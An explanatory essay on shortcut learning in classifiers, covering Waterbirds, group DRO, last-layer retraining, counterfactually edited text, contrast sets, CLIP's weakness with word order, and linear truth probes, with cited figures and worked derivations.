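Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the dataset by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting each one onto a picture of a forest, a lake or the ocean. They put 95% of the landbirds on land and 95% of the waterbirds on water, which gives a training set of 4,795 images:

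| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| **Landbirds** | 3,498 | 184 |
| **Waterbirds** | 56 | 1,057 |

A classifier that used only the background would label 95% of these images correctly and mislabel every image in the two small groups. Only those 240 images show that the background doesn't determine the label. In the test set, half the birds of each kind are on each background.

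### What the counts reward

Within each class, Sagawa and colleagues assigned birds to backgrounds at random, so the look of a bird $b$ and the type of background $a$ are independent once we know the label. Bayes' rule then splits the ideal logit gap into two terms:

$$\log\frac{p(\text{waterbird} \mid b, a)}{p(\text{landbird} \mid b, a)} = \log\frac{p(b \mid \text{waterbird})}{p(b \mid \text{landbird})} + \log\frac{n_{\text{waterbird},\,a}}{n_{\text{landbird},\,a}},$$

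where $n$ is the number of images in a cell of the table. The second term is $\log(1057/184) = 1.75$ on water and $\log(56/3498) = -4.13$ on land. A network that outputs the true probabilities for this collection will therefore call a bird on land a waterbird only if its appearance is more than 62 times as common among waterbirds as among landbirds.

Using the background is therefore the best policy for birds in these proportions, at least when the bird itself leaves some doubt, but it becomes a mistake when the proportions change. Giving the two labels equal weight wouldn't remove the problem, because the background term would then be 2.94 on water and −2.94 on land, as far apart as before. The term is zero on both backgrounds only when each background has as many landbirds as waterbirds.

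Trained networks seem to combine the two kinds of evidence in roughly this way. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a network's logit for a Waterbirds image was close to the sum of its logits for the bird alone and the background alone.

### Animals in unfamiliar places

The proportions in ordinary photographs can be just as uneven, even though nobody sets them. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) gave a commercial image-labelling service three photographs of cows. The service labelled a cow in an Alpine pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For the other two photographs, which showed cows by the sea, "cow" was not among its top five labels.

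Beery and colleagues also ran a larger experiment with automatic wildlife cameras in the American Southwest. Each camera stays in one place, so its background hardly changes, and each place has its own mix of species. They trained a network, already pretrained on ImageNet, to recognise 15 kinds of animal on 13,553 images from ten locations. They then tested it on images from those locations on other days and from nine new locations.

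| Images | Error at known locations | Error at new locations |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Cropped to the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% |

Cropping away most of the background more than halved both error rates, but the network still made more than twice as many errors at new locations as at familiar ones, so the background can't be the only cause. New locations also differ in lighting, camera type and viewing angle, and a training set from ten places lacks most combinations of these conditions with each species. Researchers still use these photographs to test how well classifiers work in new places, as in *WildIng* (2026).

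### Swapped backgrounds

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, isolated the effect of the background by cutting objects out of ImageNet photographs and pasting them onto other backgrounds. They sorted the images into nine broad classes, such as dogs, birds and vehicles. In one version, each object's new background came from another image of the same class, and in a second, it came from an image of a random class. Both versions contain the same traces of cutting and pasting, so the difference in accuracy between them measures the effect of a mismatched background.

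Accuracy was 6 to 14 percentage points lower with random backgrounds for networks trained on all of ImageNet, and about 13 to 22 points lower for networks trained only on the nine classes. Xiao and colleagues checked whether ImageNet's finer labels or its larger number of images explained the smaller drop, but found no evidence for either in a preliminary test. They also searched for the most misleading background for each object. For 87.5% of objects, at least one background made the network name the background's class instead of the object's.

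The researchers then trained a network on images that paired objects with random backgrounds, so the training set filled every cell of a nine-by-nine table of objects and backgrounds. On images with random backgrounds, this network was 17.3 points more accurate than one trained on the original photographs. Given only the background, it was right 15% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing and 42% to 46% for networks trained on ordinary photographs of the nine classes. But the network trained on random backgrounds was less accurate on the original photographs, where the background is a useful clue.

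Newer networks show the same weakness. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, tested 35 models, including convolutional networks, vision transformers and CLIP. They pasted objects from ImageNet onto 1,137 backgrounds from which they had removed the original object. They measured the distance between an object and a background by comparing the last-layer weights for the pasted object's class with those for the removed object's class, averaging over ten networks. Every model became less accurate as this distance grew, by about 9 to 19 points between the closest and the most distant classes.

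The trend reversed for a minority of backgrounds, more often human surroundings than natural scenes. Measuring the distance between classes by the WordNet hierarchy or the wording of the class names also changed the shape of the curves, so the result applies to classes that networks represent similarly, which may not be the ones people would pair.

Bersch and colleagues also looked inside one transformer, which divides an image into patches and combines information from them into a single summary before classifying the image. In some of the images it got wrong, many patches still indicated the correct object. Using the patches to re-rank the answers raised accuracy by up to 5.7 points, although the researchers measured this on the same images they used to develop the method. Most of the accuracy lost at larger distances came from other images, in which few patches indicated the object.

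### Restoring the balance

If the missing combinations cause the problem, restoring them should reduce it. Engineers can give the rare groups more weight in the loss, discard images from the common groups, train the model to minimize the highest group loss, or refit only the last layer on balanced data. The table shows how well each method works on Waterbirds with ResNet-50.

| Training method | Pretrained on ImageNet | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy | Reported by |
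|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 63.7% | 97.0% | Sagawa and colleagues |
| Equal weight for each group | Yes | 88.0% | 95.1% | Sagawa and colleagues |
| Group DRO | Yes | 91.4% | 93.5% | Sagawa and colleagues |
| Ordinary | Yes | 74.9% | 98.1% | Kirichenko and colleagues |
| Equal numbers from each group | Yes | 89.1% | – | Kirichenko and colleagues |
| New last layer | Yes | 92.9% | 94.2% | Kirichenko and colleagues |
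| Ordinary | No | 6.9% | 88.0% | Kirichenko and colleagues |
| New last layer | No | 53.9% | 62.6% | Kirichenko and colleagues |

The two papers used different training settings, so the fairest comparisons are between rows from the same paper. The average weights each group by its share of the training set. The background was a correct clue for 95% of the training images, so the average falls when a network stops using it.

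Discarding images to balance the groups works surprisingly well. The smallest group has 56 images, so a balanced subset has only 224, less than 5% of the collection. Yet a pretrained network does much better on its worst group when trained on such a subset than when trained on the full collection.

Giving each group equal weight keeps all the images, but each waterbird on land then counts about 62 times as much as each landbird on land. In a network that can fit all its training data, this weighting has less effect as training continues. Once an example's correct logit exceeds the other by a wide gap, its loss is about $e^{-\text{gap}}$. Multiplying that loss by 62 has the same effect as narrowing the gap by $\log 62$, or about 4.1, which matters less as the gap grows. A linear classifier would approach the same maximum-margin boundary with or without the extra weight. Discarding images can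 change that boundary because it removes their constraints on the margin.

Equal weights can also fail for other reasons. Sagawa and colleagues tried them on a task in which the network judges whether one sentence contradicts another. In the training data, words such as "never" and "nothing" are more common in contradictions, so the network can use them as a shortcut. Equal weights lowered worst-group accuracy from 66.4% under ordinary training to 64.8%, apparently because training overemphasised a rare group at the expense of the others. Group DRO reached 77.7%.

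### Training for the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, chooses the network's weights $\theta$ to solve

$$\min_\theta \; \max_g \; \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell_i(\theta),$$

where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in group $g$ and $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$. Ordinary training can accept a high loss on waterbirds on land because they make up only 1.2% of the images. Group DRO can't, since lowering the loss on the other groups doesn't help while that group has the highest loss.

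The procedure keeps a weight $q_g$ for every group and alternates between two steps. It first multiplies each $q_g$ by $e^{\eta L_g}$, where $L_g$ is the group's current loss and $\eta$ is a step size, and rescales the weights to sum to one. It then updates the network to lower the weighted loss $\sum_g q_g L_g$. If $\eta$ is 0.1 and one group has a loss of 2 while the others have a loss of 0.1, that group's weight grows by about 21% relative to the others in one step. Unlike fixed weights, these depend on how hard each group is for the network to classify.

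The method has little effect once a network fits every training image, because the loss is then close to zero in all the groups. Sagawa and colleagues therefore stopped the network from fitting the training set perfectly, either by making the penalty on large weights 10,000 times stronger than usual or by training for only one pass through the data. All the networks in this table were pretrained on ImageNet.

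| Setting | Ordinary, worst group in training | Ordinary, worst group in test | Group DRO, worst group in training | Group DRO, worst group in test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual penalty, long training | 100.0% | 60.0% | 100.0% | 76.9% |
| Strong penalty | 35.7% | 21.3% | 97.5% | 84.6% |
| One pass | 7.1% | 6.7% | 74.2% | 86.0% |

In the first row, ordinary training classifies every training image correctly but only 60% of the worst group in the test set, which suggests that the network memorised many of the exceptions. The strong penalty makes memorising harder, and ordinary training then fails to fit the rare group. Group DRO has to fit that group too, and under the same penalty what it learns generalises much better to new images.

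Because small groups are still easier to memorise than large ones, Sagawa and colleagues added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss before taking the maximum, where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in the group. With $C = 2$, the value that worked best on Waterbirds, the added term is 0.27 for waterbirds on land and 0.03 for landbirds on land. With the strong penalty, the adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%.

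### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network in the ordinary way, froze its representation, and replaced its last layer with a new one fitted on held-out images with equal numbers from each group. On Waterbirds, only about 500 images were enough to raise worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9%. Since the representation had not changed, the original network must already have represented the birds well but given them too little weight in its answers.

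Results from different training settings support this explanation. Across eight combinations of settings, the original networks' worst-group accuracy ranged from 24.1% to 76.5%, but after refitting the last layer it was always between 88.0% and 93.1%. The settings strongly affected how the network used the background but had much less effect on what a new last layer could recover.

However, most of what the new layer recovered on Waterbirds probably came from ImageNet pretraining. A last layer fitted to an ImageNet network that had never trained on Waterbirds reached 88.7% worst-group accuracy. Without pretraining, refitting the last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 6.9% to only 53.9%, perhaps because 4,795 images are too few to learn about birds from scratch.

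CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, provides better evidence that a network can learn the core feature from skewed data. The task is to recognise blond hair, and gender is the spurious feature because fewer than 1% of the 162,770 training images show blond men. For a network with no pretraining, refitting the last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 39.8% to 85.0%. In another experiment, a small network, also without pretraining, learned to sort coloured digits into five classes, each always in its own colour. At first it got none of its worst group right. With a new last layer it got 77.3% right, compared with 94.5% for a network trained on randomly coloured digits.

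Refitting the last layer also works better if the rare groups were not in the original training set. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a CelebA network without blond men, then refitted its last layer with photographs of them, and reached 89.0%. When the network had already trained on those photographs, refitting on them gave 80.7%. A network may memorise the exceptions it trains on, so that the last layer learns less from them that applies to new ones.

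Refitting works better for some cues than for others. On Geirhos and colleagues' images with conflicting shape and texture, an ImageNet network classified by shape 21.4% of the time. Refitting its last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while training all the layers on them raised it to 81.4%. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) examined the method on medical data and concluded that it can improve the worst group's accuracy but remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

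### Where the shortcut enters the network

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, measured how much each part of a network contributes to a shortcut. They made a clean version of Waterbirds, in which the background was unrelated to the bird, and a skewed version, in which the background almost always matched the bird. They then divided pretrained networks into six blocks of layers, with only the final linear layer in the last block.

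Their method trains two networks side by side. The first learns from one version of the data, and the second shares some of the first network's blocks but trains the rest on the other version. The researchers varied which blocks the networks shared to measure how the error changes when only part of a network learns from skewed data. In ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, the test error was 2.1% after training entirely on clean data and 18.2% after training entirely on skewed data, leaving a gap of about 16 percentage points to explain.

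Training the first five blocks on skewed data and only the final layer on clean data, which is close to what Kirichenko and colleagues did, removed 67% of the extra error. Tsoy and Konstantinov call the extra error that remains in such a test "core feature forgetting", because later layers can't recover what earlier ones have lost. Training the fifth block on clean data as well removed nearly all of the remaining error, so the forgetting happened almost entirely in the last two blocks.

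The researchers also tried the reverse, training the early blocks on clean data and the later ones on skewed data. Training only the final layer on skewed data caused less than 1% of the extra error. The error rose as more of the blocks before it also learned from skewed data, an effect they call spurious feature encoding. They conclude that shallow layers mostly add the spurious feature and deep layers mostly lose the core one.

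The depth at which a network picks up a shortcut depends on the shortcut, so "shallow" is relative. In ResNet-18 on Waterbirds, the fifth of the six blocks contributed most to encoding the shortcut, about 35%. On CelebA, the fifth block contributed around 60% in all four kinds of network. When the shortcut was a clearly visible digit in the corner of CIFAR-10 images, a small transformer encoded most of it in its second and third blocks.

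These results partly agree with those of Kirichenko and colleagues. Across the four networks, training the final layer on clean Waterbirds data removed 67% to 80% of the extra error, so most of the core feature was available to a linear classifier. But the remaining 20% to 33% came from earlier layers, which a new final layer can't repair.

In the reverse experiment, the last layer used a representation learned from clean data and relied almost entirely on the bird, even though the background matched the label in nearly all of the layer's own training images. This also complicates the idea that the last layer causes the reliance on the background. The weight the last layer gives the background therefore depends on how strongly the representation expresses the background, just as the linear classifier relied more on snow as the snow score grew.

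### Someone has to name the missing combination

The group table doesn't show which feature is spurious, because that depends on the task. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks to name the background in Waterbirds instead of the bird. The birds then became the shortcut, and worst-group accuracy was 77.4%, similar to the 73.8% for networks trained to name the bird in a matching experiment. The images and the correlation were the same in both cases.

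Each repair therefore requires someone to decide which feature should not matter and to record its value for at least some of the images. Some methods reduce this work. One of them, Just Train Twice, trains an ordinary network, uses its mistakes to find the likely exceptions, and gives those more weight in a second round. It reaches 86.7% accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds without group labels for the training images. But researchers used group labels on the validation images to choose its settings, as they do for almost all such methods, according to Kirichenko and colleagues.

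Group DRO can help even when the spurious feature is only approximately guessed. Sagawa and colleagues repeated the CelebA experiment as if gender were unknown. They divided the images into 64 groups by hair colour, lipstick and four attributes that were not spurious, such as glasses and smiling. Group DRO reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the original four groups, compared with 86.7% when it had the correct groups and 37.8% for ordinary training. Lipstick works as a substitute because it is closely related to gender. A guess unrelated to the real spurious feature would balance the wrong combinations.

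Listing every suspicious attribute soon becomes impractical. Ten yes-or-no attributes and two labels make 2,048 groups, so a collection the size of Waterbirds would average about two images per group, and many groups would be empty. Reweighting the loss can't make up for an empty group, so someone would have to collect or create images for it.

Restoring one missing combination does little for the others. When Kirichenko and colleagues refitted an ImageNet network's last layer on objects with random backgrounds, the network became more accurate on objects pasted onto paintings. It improved only slightly on a collection of drawings, sculptures and other renderings of objects, because background is not the main way those differ from ImageNet images.

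Theory can sometimes establish which differences are irrelevant. Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, studied models that predict which of two search algorithms will do better at finding the lowest point of a mathematical function. Both algorithms use only the order of the function's values, so stretching the scale without changing that order can't affect the result. A model should therefore make the same prediction before and after stretching.

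The model they trained did not, explaining 85% of the variation in the results on the original functions but only 23% on stretched versions. A model that used only the rank order of the values explained 66% on both, because stretching doesn't change rank order. Tanaka and colleagues also added stretched functions to the training data, which supplied the missing combinations. This improved predictions on stretched functions for every set of algorithms they studied, but it lowered the share of variation explained on the original functions by up to 31 percentage points.

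## Training on pairs that differ in one respect

Balancing the groups in Waterbirds works only if someone has already identified the background as the feature that should not matter. Training on pairs can rule out such features without anyone having to list them. Suppose an engineer takes a photograph of a dog on snow, replaces the dog with a wolf in the same pose, and changes nothing else. The snow, light and camera angle are the same in both pictures, so none of them can separate the two labels.

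Researchers have built pairs that differ in one respect from film reviews, image captions and statements given to language models. A model trained on these pairs can still respond to any difference between the two items in a pair, including traces of how the pairs were made.

### Film reviews with the opposite verdict

For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowd workers to rewrite negative film reviews as positive ones and positive reviews as negative. Workers had to keep the text coherent and avoid unnecessary changes. In one review of a sports film, a worker changed one of the "worst" scenes to one of the "wildest" and raised the rating from three stars to eight, but left the film and its genre the same. After some rewrites were rejected, 1,707 pairs remained for training and 488 for testing.

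Among the original reviews, "horror" is more common in negative ones and "romantic" in positive ones, so a classifier that counts words uses both. The editors left such words alone. Suppose "horror" appears in 30% of the negative originals and 10% of the positive ones. It then appears in 30% of the positive rewrites and 10% of the negative ones, which makes 20% of each class in the combined set. When training starts from zero weights, a word with the same average in both classes gets no weight in the first step. The same is true of every word the editors left unchanged.

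The table compares BERT, a language model already trained on a large amount of other text, with a linear classifier that uses only word frequencies.

| Training reviews | Word frequencies, originals | Word frequencies, edited | BERT, originals | BERT, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 originals | 80.0% | 51.0% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 1,700 edited | 58.3% | 91.2% | 80.4% | 90.8% |
| Both, 3,400 in all | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% |
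| 3,400 originals | 85.1% | 54.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% |
| 19,000 originals | 87.8% | 60.9% | 93.2% | 88.3% |
| 19,000 originals and 1,700 edited | 87.8% | 76.2% | 93.2% | 93.9% |

The linear classifier trained on 1,700 original reviews did no better than guessing on edited ones. Training it on 19,000 originals raised its accuracy by only 10 percentage points, because the extra reviews had the same links between genre and verdict. Adding 1,700 edited reviews to that larger set raised it by another 15 points. BERT's accuracy depended much less on having edited reviews in the training set, perhaps because its earlier training included text in which those links did not hold.

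With 3,400 training reviews in total, replacing half of the originals with edited versions lowered accuracy on original reviews by 1.4 points for the linear classifier and 1.7 for BERT. Genre is a useful clue in the original reviews. When the researchers deleted the edited passages from the original training reviews, the linear classifier still got 57.8% of complete original reviews right, although the remaining training text was compatible with either verdict.

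Text from other sources is a better test of whether the classifiers learned more about sentiment. Kaushik and colleagues tested five kinds of classifier on Amazon reviews, Yelp reviews and Twitter posts. In 14 of the 15 comparisons, the version trained on pairs did better than the one trained on the same number of original reviews. BERT gained between 3.6 and 5.1 points.

However, the editing left traces. A version of BERT trained to tell edited reviews from originals was right 77.3% of the time. These traces alone can't show whether a review is positive or negative, because half of each class is edited. But a network could combine them with genre, treating "horror" as negative in a review that looks original and positive in one that looks edited. The gains on other sources suggest that the networks learned more than this shortcut, but don't rule out that they used it.

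Pairs can also force a model to use an input it would otherwise ignore. In natural language inference, a model takes two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and classifies whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. On SNLI, a standard dataset for this task, a network given only the hypothesis was right 69% of the time, about twice as often as if it had always given the most common answer.

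Kaushik and colleagues had workers change either the premise or the hypothesis while keeping the other fixed. The same hypothesis then appeared with all three labels, depending on the premise. A network given only hypotheses scored 60.2% on SNLI after training on 8,300 originals, but 44.0% after training on an equally large mixture of originals and edits. BERT, which was given both sentences, improved from 44.6% to 64.6% on pairs with edited premises, while its accuracy on the originals fell from 77.8% to 73.5%.

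### Edits teach what the editors changed

The cancellation that removes "horror" also removes any useful clue that the editors left unchanged. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, give the example of a premise in which a lady's two children are eating a pizza. To make the hypothesis "The two children near the lady are eating something" false, an editor changes "eating" to "drinking". Changing "two" to "three" would also have worked. But "two" appears with both labels, so a classifier can't learn from this pair that the number matters.

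The analysis uses a linear model trained with squared error. Each feature has variance 1 within each class, and its mean in one class is the negative of its mean in the other. Features are either useful or spurious, and the squared means sum to 1 within each group. Let $a$ be the part of the useful features' sum that comes from features the editors changed. Editing moves those features to the other class's mean and leaves the others unchanged.

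In the combined data, an unedited feature has the same average in both classes and no correlation with the edited features, so its weight is exactly zero. The model therefore ignores all the spurious features, and also all the useful ones that nobody edited. We can measure the damage by comparing its predictions with those of the best model that uses only useful features, on test data where the spurious features carry no information. The average squared difference is

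$$\frac{1-a}{2(1+a)} \ \text{ with edits}, \qquad \frac{1}{6} \ \text{ without them}.$$

If the editors changed features with $a = 0.9$, the error falls from 0.167 to 0.026, but if $a = 0.3$, it rises to 0.269. The break-even point is $a = 0.5$. Joshi and He give a higher value, 0.767, which doesn't seem to follow from their definitions, but the formula supports their qualitative conclusion.

They then sorted real SNLI edits by type and trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on 700 originals and 700 edits of a single type. They compared it with a network trained on 1,400 unedited examples. The columns show accuracy on test examples with different types of edit.

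| Edits in training | Words replaced | Words inserted | Quantity words changed | Negation changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.2% | 74.9% | 74.4% | 69.3% |
| Words replaced | 79.7% | 68.6% | 69.9% | 66.0% |
| Words inserted | 67.8% | 79.3% | 66.3% | 55.0% |
| Short phrases replaced | 77.1% | 76.4% | 71.3% | 66.8% |

Training on replaced or inserted words raised accuracy on the same type of edit and lowered it on the other types in the table. Training on replaced phrases, a broader category that overlaps with the others, carried over better. Accuracy varied by up to 5 points between runs, so the smaller differences are uncertain, but that variation is too small to explain the 14-point fall on negation after training on insertions.

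When Joshi and He ran the same experiment on a collection of yes-or-no questions, training on replaced words instead raised accuracy on all five types of edit they tested. Only 683 of the 9,427 training examples were edits, so the network could still learn other clues from thousands of unedited questions.

With the number of SNLI examples fixed at 1,400, using more types of edit also raised accuracy on MNLI, a separate collection. But collecting more edited examples helped less and less, and beyond about 2,000 examples, unedited data did better. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) similarly found that adding edited examples improved generalisation, but only as much as adding the same amount of ordinary data.

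Editors can also create a new shortcut, because an easy way to make a hypothesis contradict its premise is to add "not". In the original examples, most hypotheses with a negation word were already contradictions, and the edits increased that share. Joshi and He tested the networks on MNLI examples whose hypothesis had a negation word but did not contradict the premise. Accuracy was 63.3% after training on unedited data and 55.7% after training on edited data.

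This evidence is less favourable than the results for film reviews, perhaps because the tasks differ. A long review usually has many signs of its verdict, and different editors change different ones. When two workers edited the same review, only about a quarter of the words that either changed were changed by both. A hypothesis in SNLI is a single sentence, and changing one word is often enough to reverse its label. Looser edits may help by changing more of the useful clues. Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022), in *NeuroCounterfactuals*, used a language model to rewrite documents more freely, and the rewrites worked better than human edits for sentiment classification in some settings.

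### Edited examples as tests

An edited example can also test a classifier that never trained on edits. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, asked experts, often the people who had built a dataset, to make small changes to its test examples that usually reversed the correct answer. Formally, a contrast set for an example $x$ is a sample from

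$$\{(x', y') : d(x, x') < \varepsilon\},$$

where $y'$ is the correct label of $x'$ and $d$ measures how different two examples are. In practice the experts judged for themselves which changes were small.

The researchers measured accuracy on the edited examples and consistency, the share of sets in which the model classifies the original and every edit correctly. A model unaffected by the edits would give the same answer throughout a set, so its consistency would be zero on sets where the label changes. On film reviews, BERT's accuracy was 93.8% on the ordinary test and 84.2% on the edits, and its consistency was 77.8%. These figures imply that in about 16% of the pairs, BERT classified the original correctly but wrongly gave the edited review the same label. Nearly all its errors on edits were of this kind.

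In a test with sentences about pairs of photographs, one edit changed dogs to cats and another changed two dogs to three. Accuracy fell from 76.4% on the originals to 61.1% on the edited versions, and consistency was only 30.1%. People did about as well on edited film reviews (93.9%) as on the originals (94.3%).

The clearest failure was in a program that analyses grammar. In "We ate spaghetti with forks", the last two words describe the eating, while in "We ate spaghetti with meatballs" they describe the spaghetti. The program had to choose between these two kinds of reading, and its consistency was 17.3%. Gardner and colleagues conclude that it decided mostly from the words around "with" and almost never changed its answer when the final noun changed. An ordinary test set would rarely reveal this, because few of its sentences share the same opening words.

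These tests check the boundary close to known examples. A failure shows that the boundary is wrong there, but it may still be wrong when the model passes, because the experts can't write every possible variation. The tests are more informative if the model hasn't trained on edits of the same type. For example, the network that Joshi and He trained on inserted words would look better than the one trained without edits on a test of insertions, but much worse on a test of negation.

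### A new list of classes in every batch

CLIP learns from photographs paired with captions, without a fixed list of classes. One network turns an image into a list of numbers, and a second does the same for a caption. CLIP scales both lists to length 1 and measures their similarity by the inner product. Let $s_{ij}$ be the similarity between image $i$ and caption $j$ in a batch of $N$ pairs. As *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) sets out, the loss for image $i$ is

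$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s_{ij}/\tau}} = \log\Bigl(1 + \sum_{j \neq i} e^{(s_{ij} - s_{ii})/\tau}\Bigr).$$

This is ordinary cross-entropy with the captions in the batch as the classes. The logits are the similarities divided by a constant $\tau$, and each caption's representation serves as the weights for its class. A second term classifies each caption among the $N$ images, and the full loss averages the two terms. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) reports that $\tau$ was 0.01 by the end of CLIP's training. At that value, a caption whose similarity to the image is 0.05 higher than another's is $e^5$, or about 148, times as probable.

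The contrasts for an image therefore depend on which other captions share its batch. Suppose the image shows a horse eating grass, and the other captions describe kitchens, buses and tennis matches. The words "horse" and "grass" are enough to pick out the right caption, whatever their order. CLIP's training batches held about 32,000 pairs, but even that many web captions are unlikely to include one with the same words in a different order.

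If the caption network ignores word order, "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse" have the same similarity to the photograph. The loss can still be close to zero if the second caption isn't in the batch. Including it adds a term equal to $e^0 = 1$ to the sum, so the loss can't fall below $\log 2$, or about 0.69, until the network learns to respond to order.

*When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) tested how much CLIP uses word order. Given an image, CLIP had to choose between a correct caption and one with the two objects swapped. It was right 59% of the time, averaged over 48 relations such as "eating" and "behind". Guessing would give 50%. When two attributes were swapped instead, such as "crouched" and "open" in "the crouched cat and the open door", it was right 62% of the time.

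The researchers also showed that much of the task CLIP trains on can be done without word order. In one collection of 1,000 images, CLIP ranked a correct caption first for 78.4% of the images, and for 58.7% after the researchers shuffled all the words in every caption. The drop is too large to call word order irrelevant, although some of it may come from shuffled text being unlike anything in training.

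### Captions with the words exchanged

The obvious remedy is to add the missing captions to the batch. Yuksekgonul and colleagues took captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and swapped nouns, adjectives, adverbs, verb phrases or noun phrases within each caption. They added the altered captions to the batch as hard negatives, along with photographs similar to those already in it. They then trained one copy of CLIP further on these batches and another on COCO without either addition.

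| Test | CLIP | More training, no hard negatives | More training, hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects exchanged | 59% | 63% | 81% |
| Attributes exchanged | 62% | 65% | 71% |
| Original COCO caption or four reordered ones | 46% | 36% | 86% |
| ImageNet classification | 75% | 74% | 72% |
| Correct COCO caption ranked first | 50% | 59% | 56% |

The middle column is the most useful control. More training on ordinary captions made CLIP better at finding the right caption in a collection but worse at telling it from a reordered version. Training with hard negatives reversed this loss but slightly worsened performance on the other tasks. The control lacked both the hard-negative captions and the extra photographs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the captions, but they are the more likely cause of the gain on reordered text.

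The average for exchanged objects combines very different results for different relations. After training with hard negatives, accuracy rose from 47% to 99% for "wearing" and from 57% to 100% for "eating", but fell from 56% to 29% for "behind". Accuracy after training was 50% for "to the left of" and "to the right of", the same as guessing. Those two relations make up 65% of the test cases but count for only two of the 48 relations in the average.

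A model can reject "the shirt is wearing the man" from the wording alone, but it needs the photograph to decide whether a dog is to the left of a tree. An accuracy far below 50% is hard to explain if the model merely couldn't detect how the objects were arranged. It would make sense if training had taught the model to favor certain word orders regardless of what the photograph shows.

*SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found this weakness in all the tests of this kind that it examined. Models that saw only the captions did better on them than the leading models that combined images with text. The wrong captions were often nonsensical or ungrammatical, so a model could detect them from the text alone. *SugarCrepe* introduced a new test, using a language model to write natural-sounding wrong captions and removing biases that would give the answer away. Training with hard negatives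 improved results on this test much less than earlier tests had suggested.

### Correct captions in other words

A caption can also change without becoming wrong. Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues (2024), in *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality*, gave each image three captions: the original, a wrong one with a small change, and a correct one with an equally small change. If the grass is brown, for example, "blue grass" is wrong but "chestnut grass" is still correct. In other captions they swapped the order of whole descriptions, turning "the crouched cat and the open door" into "the open door and the crouched cat".

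A good model should score both correct captions above the wrong one. The next table covers the captions with one word or phrase replaced. DAC-LLM is a version of CLIP from earlier work, trained on several generated captions per image as well as hard negatives. The last two models are by Kamath and colleagues. The final column is derived from the two before it.

| Model | Original beats wrong caption | Both correct captions beat it | Only one beats it | Neither beats it |
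|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50.0% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| CLIP | 61.6% | 46.8% | 23.2% | 30.0% |
| DAC-LLM | 87.6% | 48.9% | 40.1% | 11.0% |
| Hard negatives only | 73.9% | 55.7% | 21.0% | 23.3% |
| Hard negatives and correct rewordings | 69.0% | 58.0% | 16.9% | 25.1% |

On the usual test, shown in the first column, DAC-LLM scored 26 points higher than CLIP. But the share of images for which it scored both correct captions above the wrong one was only 2 points higher. On most of the images where it improved, it scored the original caption above the wrong one but did not do the same for the rewording. On average, correct rewordings scored slightly lower than wrong captions (0.131 against 0.134), while originals scored 0.160. People ranked the captions correctly for 97% of these images.

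Kamath and colleagues attribute this to the lack of altered but correct captions in the training pairs. Since every altered caption was wrong, a model could lower the loss by detecting alterations, without working out whether the meaning had changed.

The side effect varies between models. The researchers tested seven versions of CLIP from earlier work, all trained with hard negatives. On captions with replaced words, five separated the two correct captions more often than CLIP did, and two did so less often. The split was also five to two on captions with exchanged phrases, though not with the same five models above CLIP. The increases were largest when models trained on replaced words were tested on replaced words.

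To fill the empty cell, the researchers had a language model write a correct rewording for each of about 592,000 captions, then trained CLIP on these together with hard negatives. Of the models in the table, this model most often scored both correct captions above the wrong one and least often scored only one above it. A model trained on rewordings without hard negatives did worse, scoring both correct captions above the wrong one 49.8% of the time, because its training data had no examples of a small change that made a caption wrong.

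As with the edits to SNLI, training on pairs with one type of change helped a model less with other types. Training with exchanged phrases, both correct and incorrect, raised CLIP's score on replaced words from 46.8% to only 51.6%, while training with replaced words raised it to 59.0%.

CLIP's difficulty with word order may lie mainly in how it compares images with text, as the title of *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) suggests. If so, the image and caption representations can each hold information about which attribute belongs to which object, even though their similarity score reflects little of it.

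### Statements that differ in truth

Researchers also use contrasting pairs to search a language model's activations for information about truth. They run pairs of statements such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan" through the model, record the activations, and train a linear probe to tell the true statements from the false ones. The pairs affect only which direction in the activations the probe picks out.

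Each pair holds the topic and sentence form fixed, so the probe can't succeed by recognising statements about Paris. But it can still use anything else that changes along with truth. For example, "Paris" appears with "France" in text far more often than with "Japan", so a probe could separate the two sentences by how familiar the combination is. To rule this out, the training pairs would need to include some true statements with unusual word combinations and some false ones that sound familiar, such as common misconceptions.

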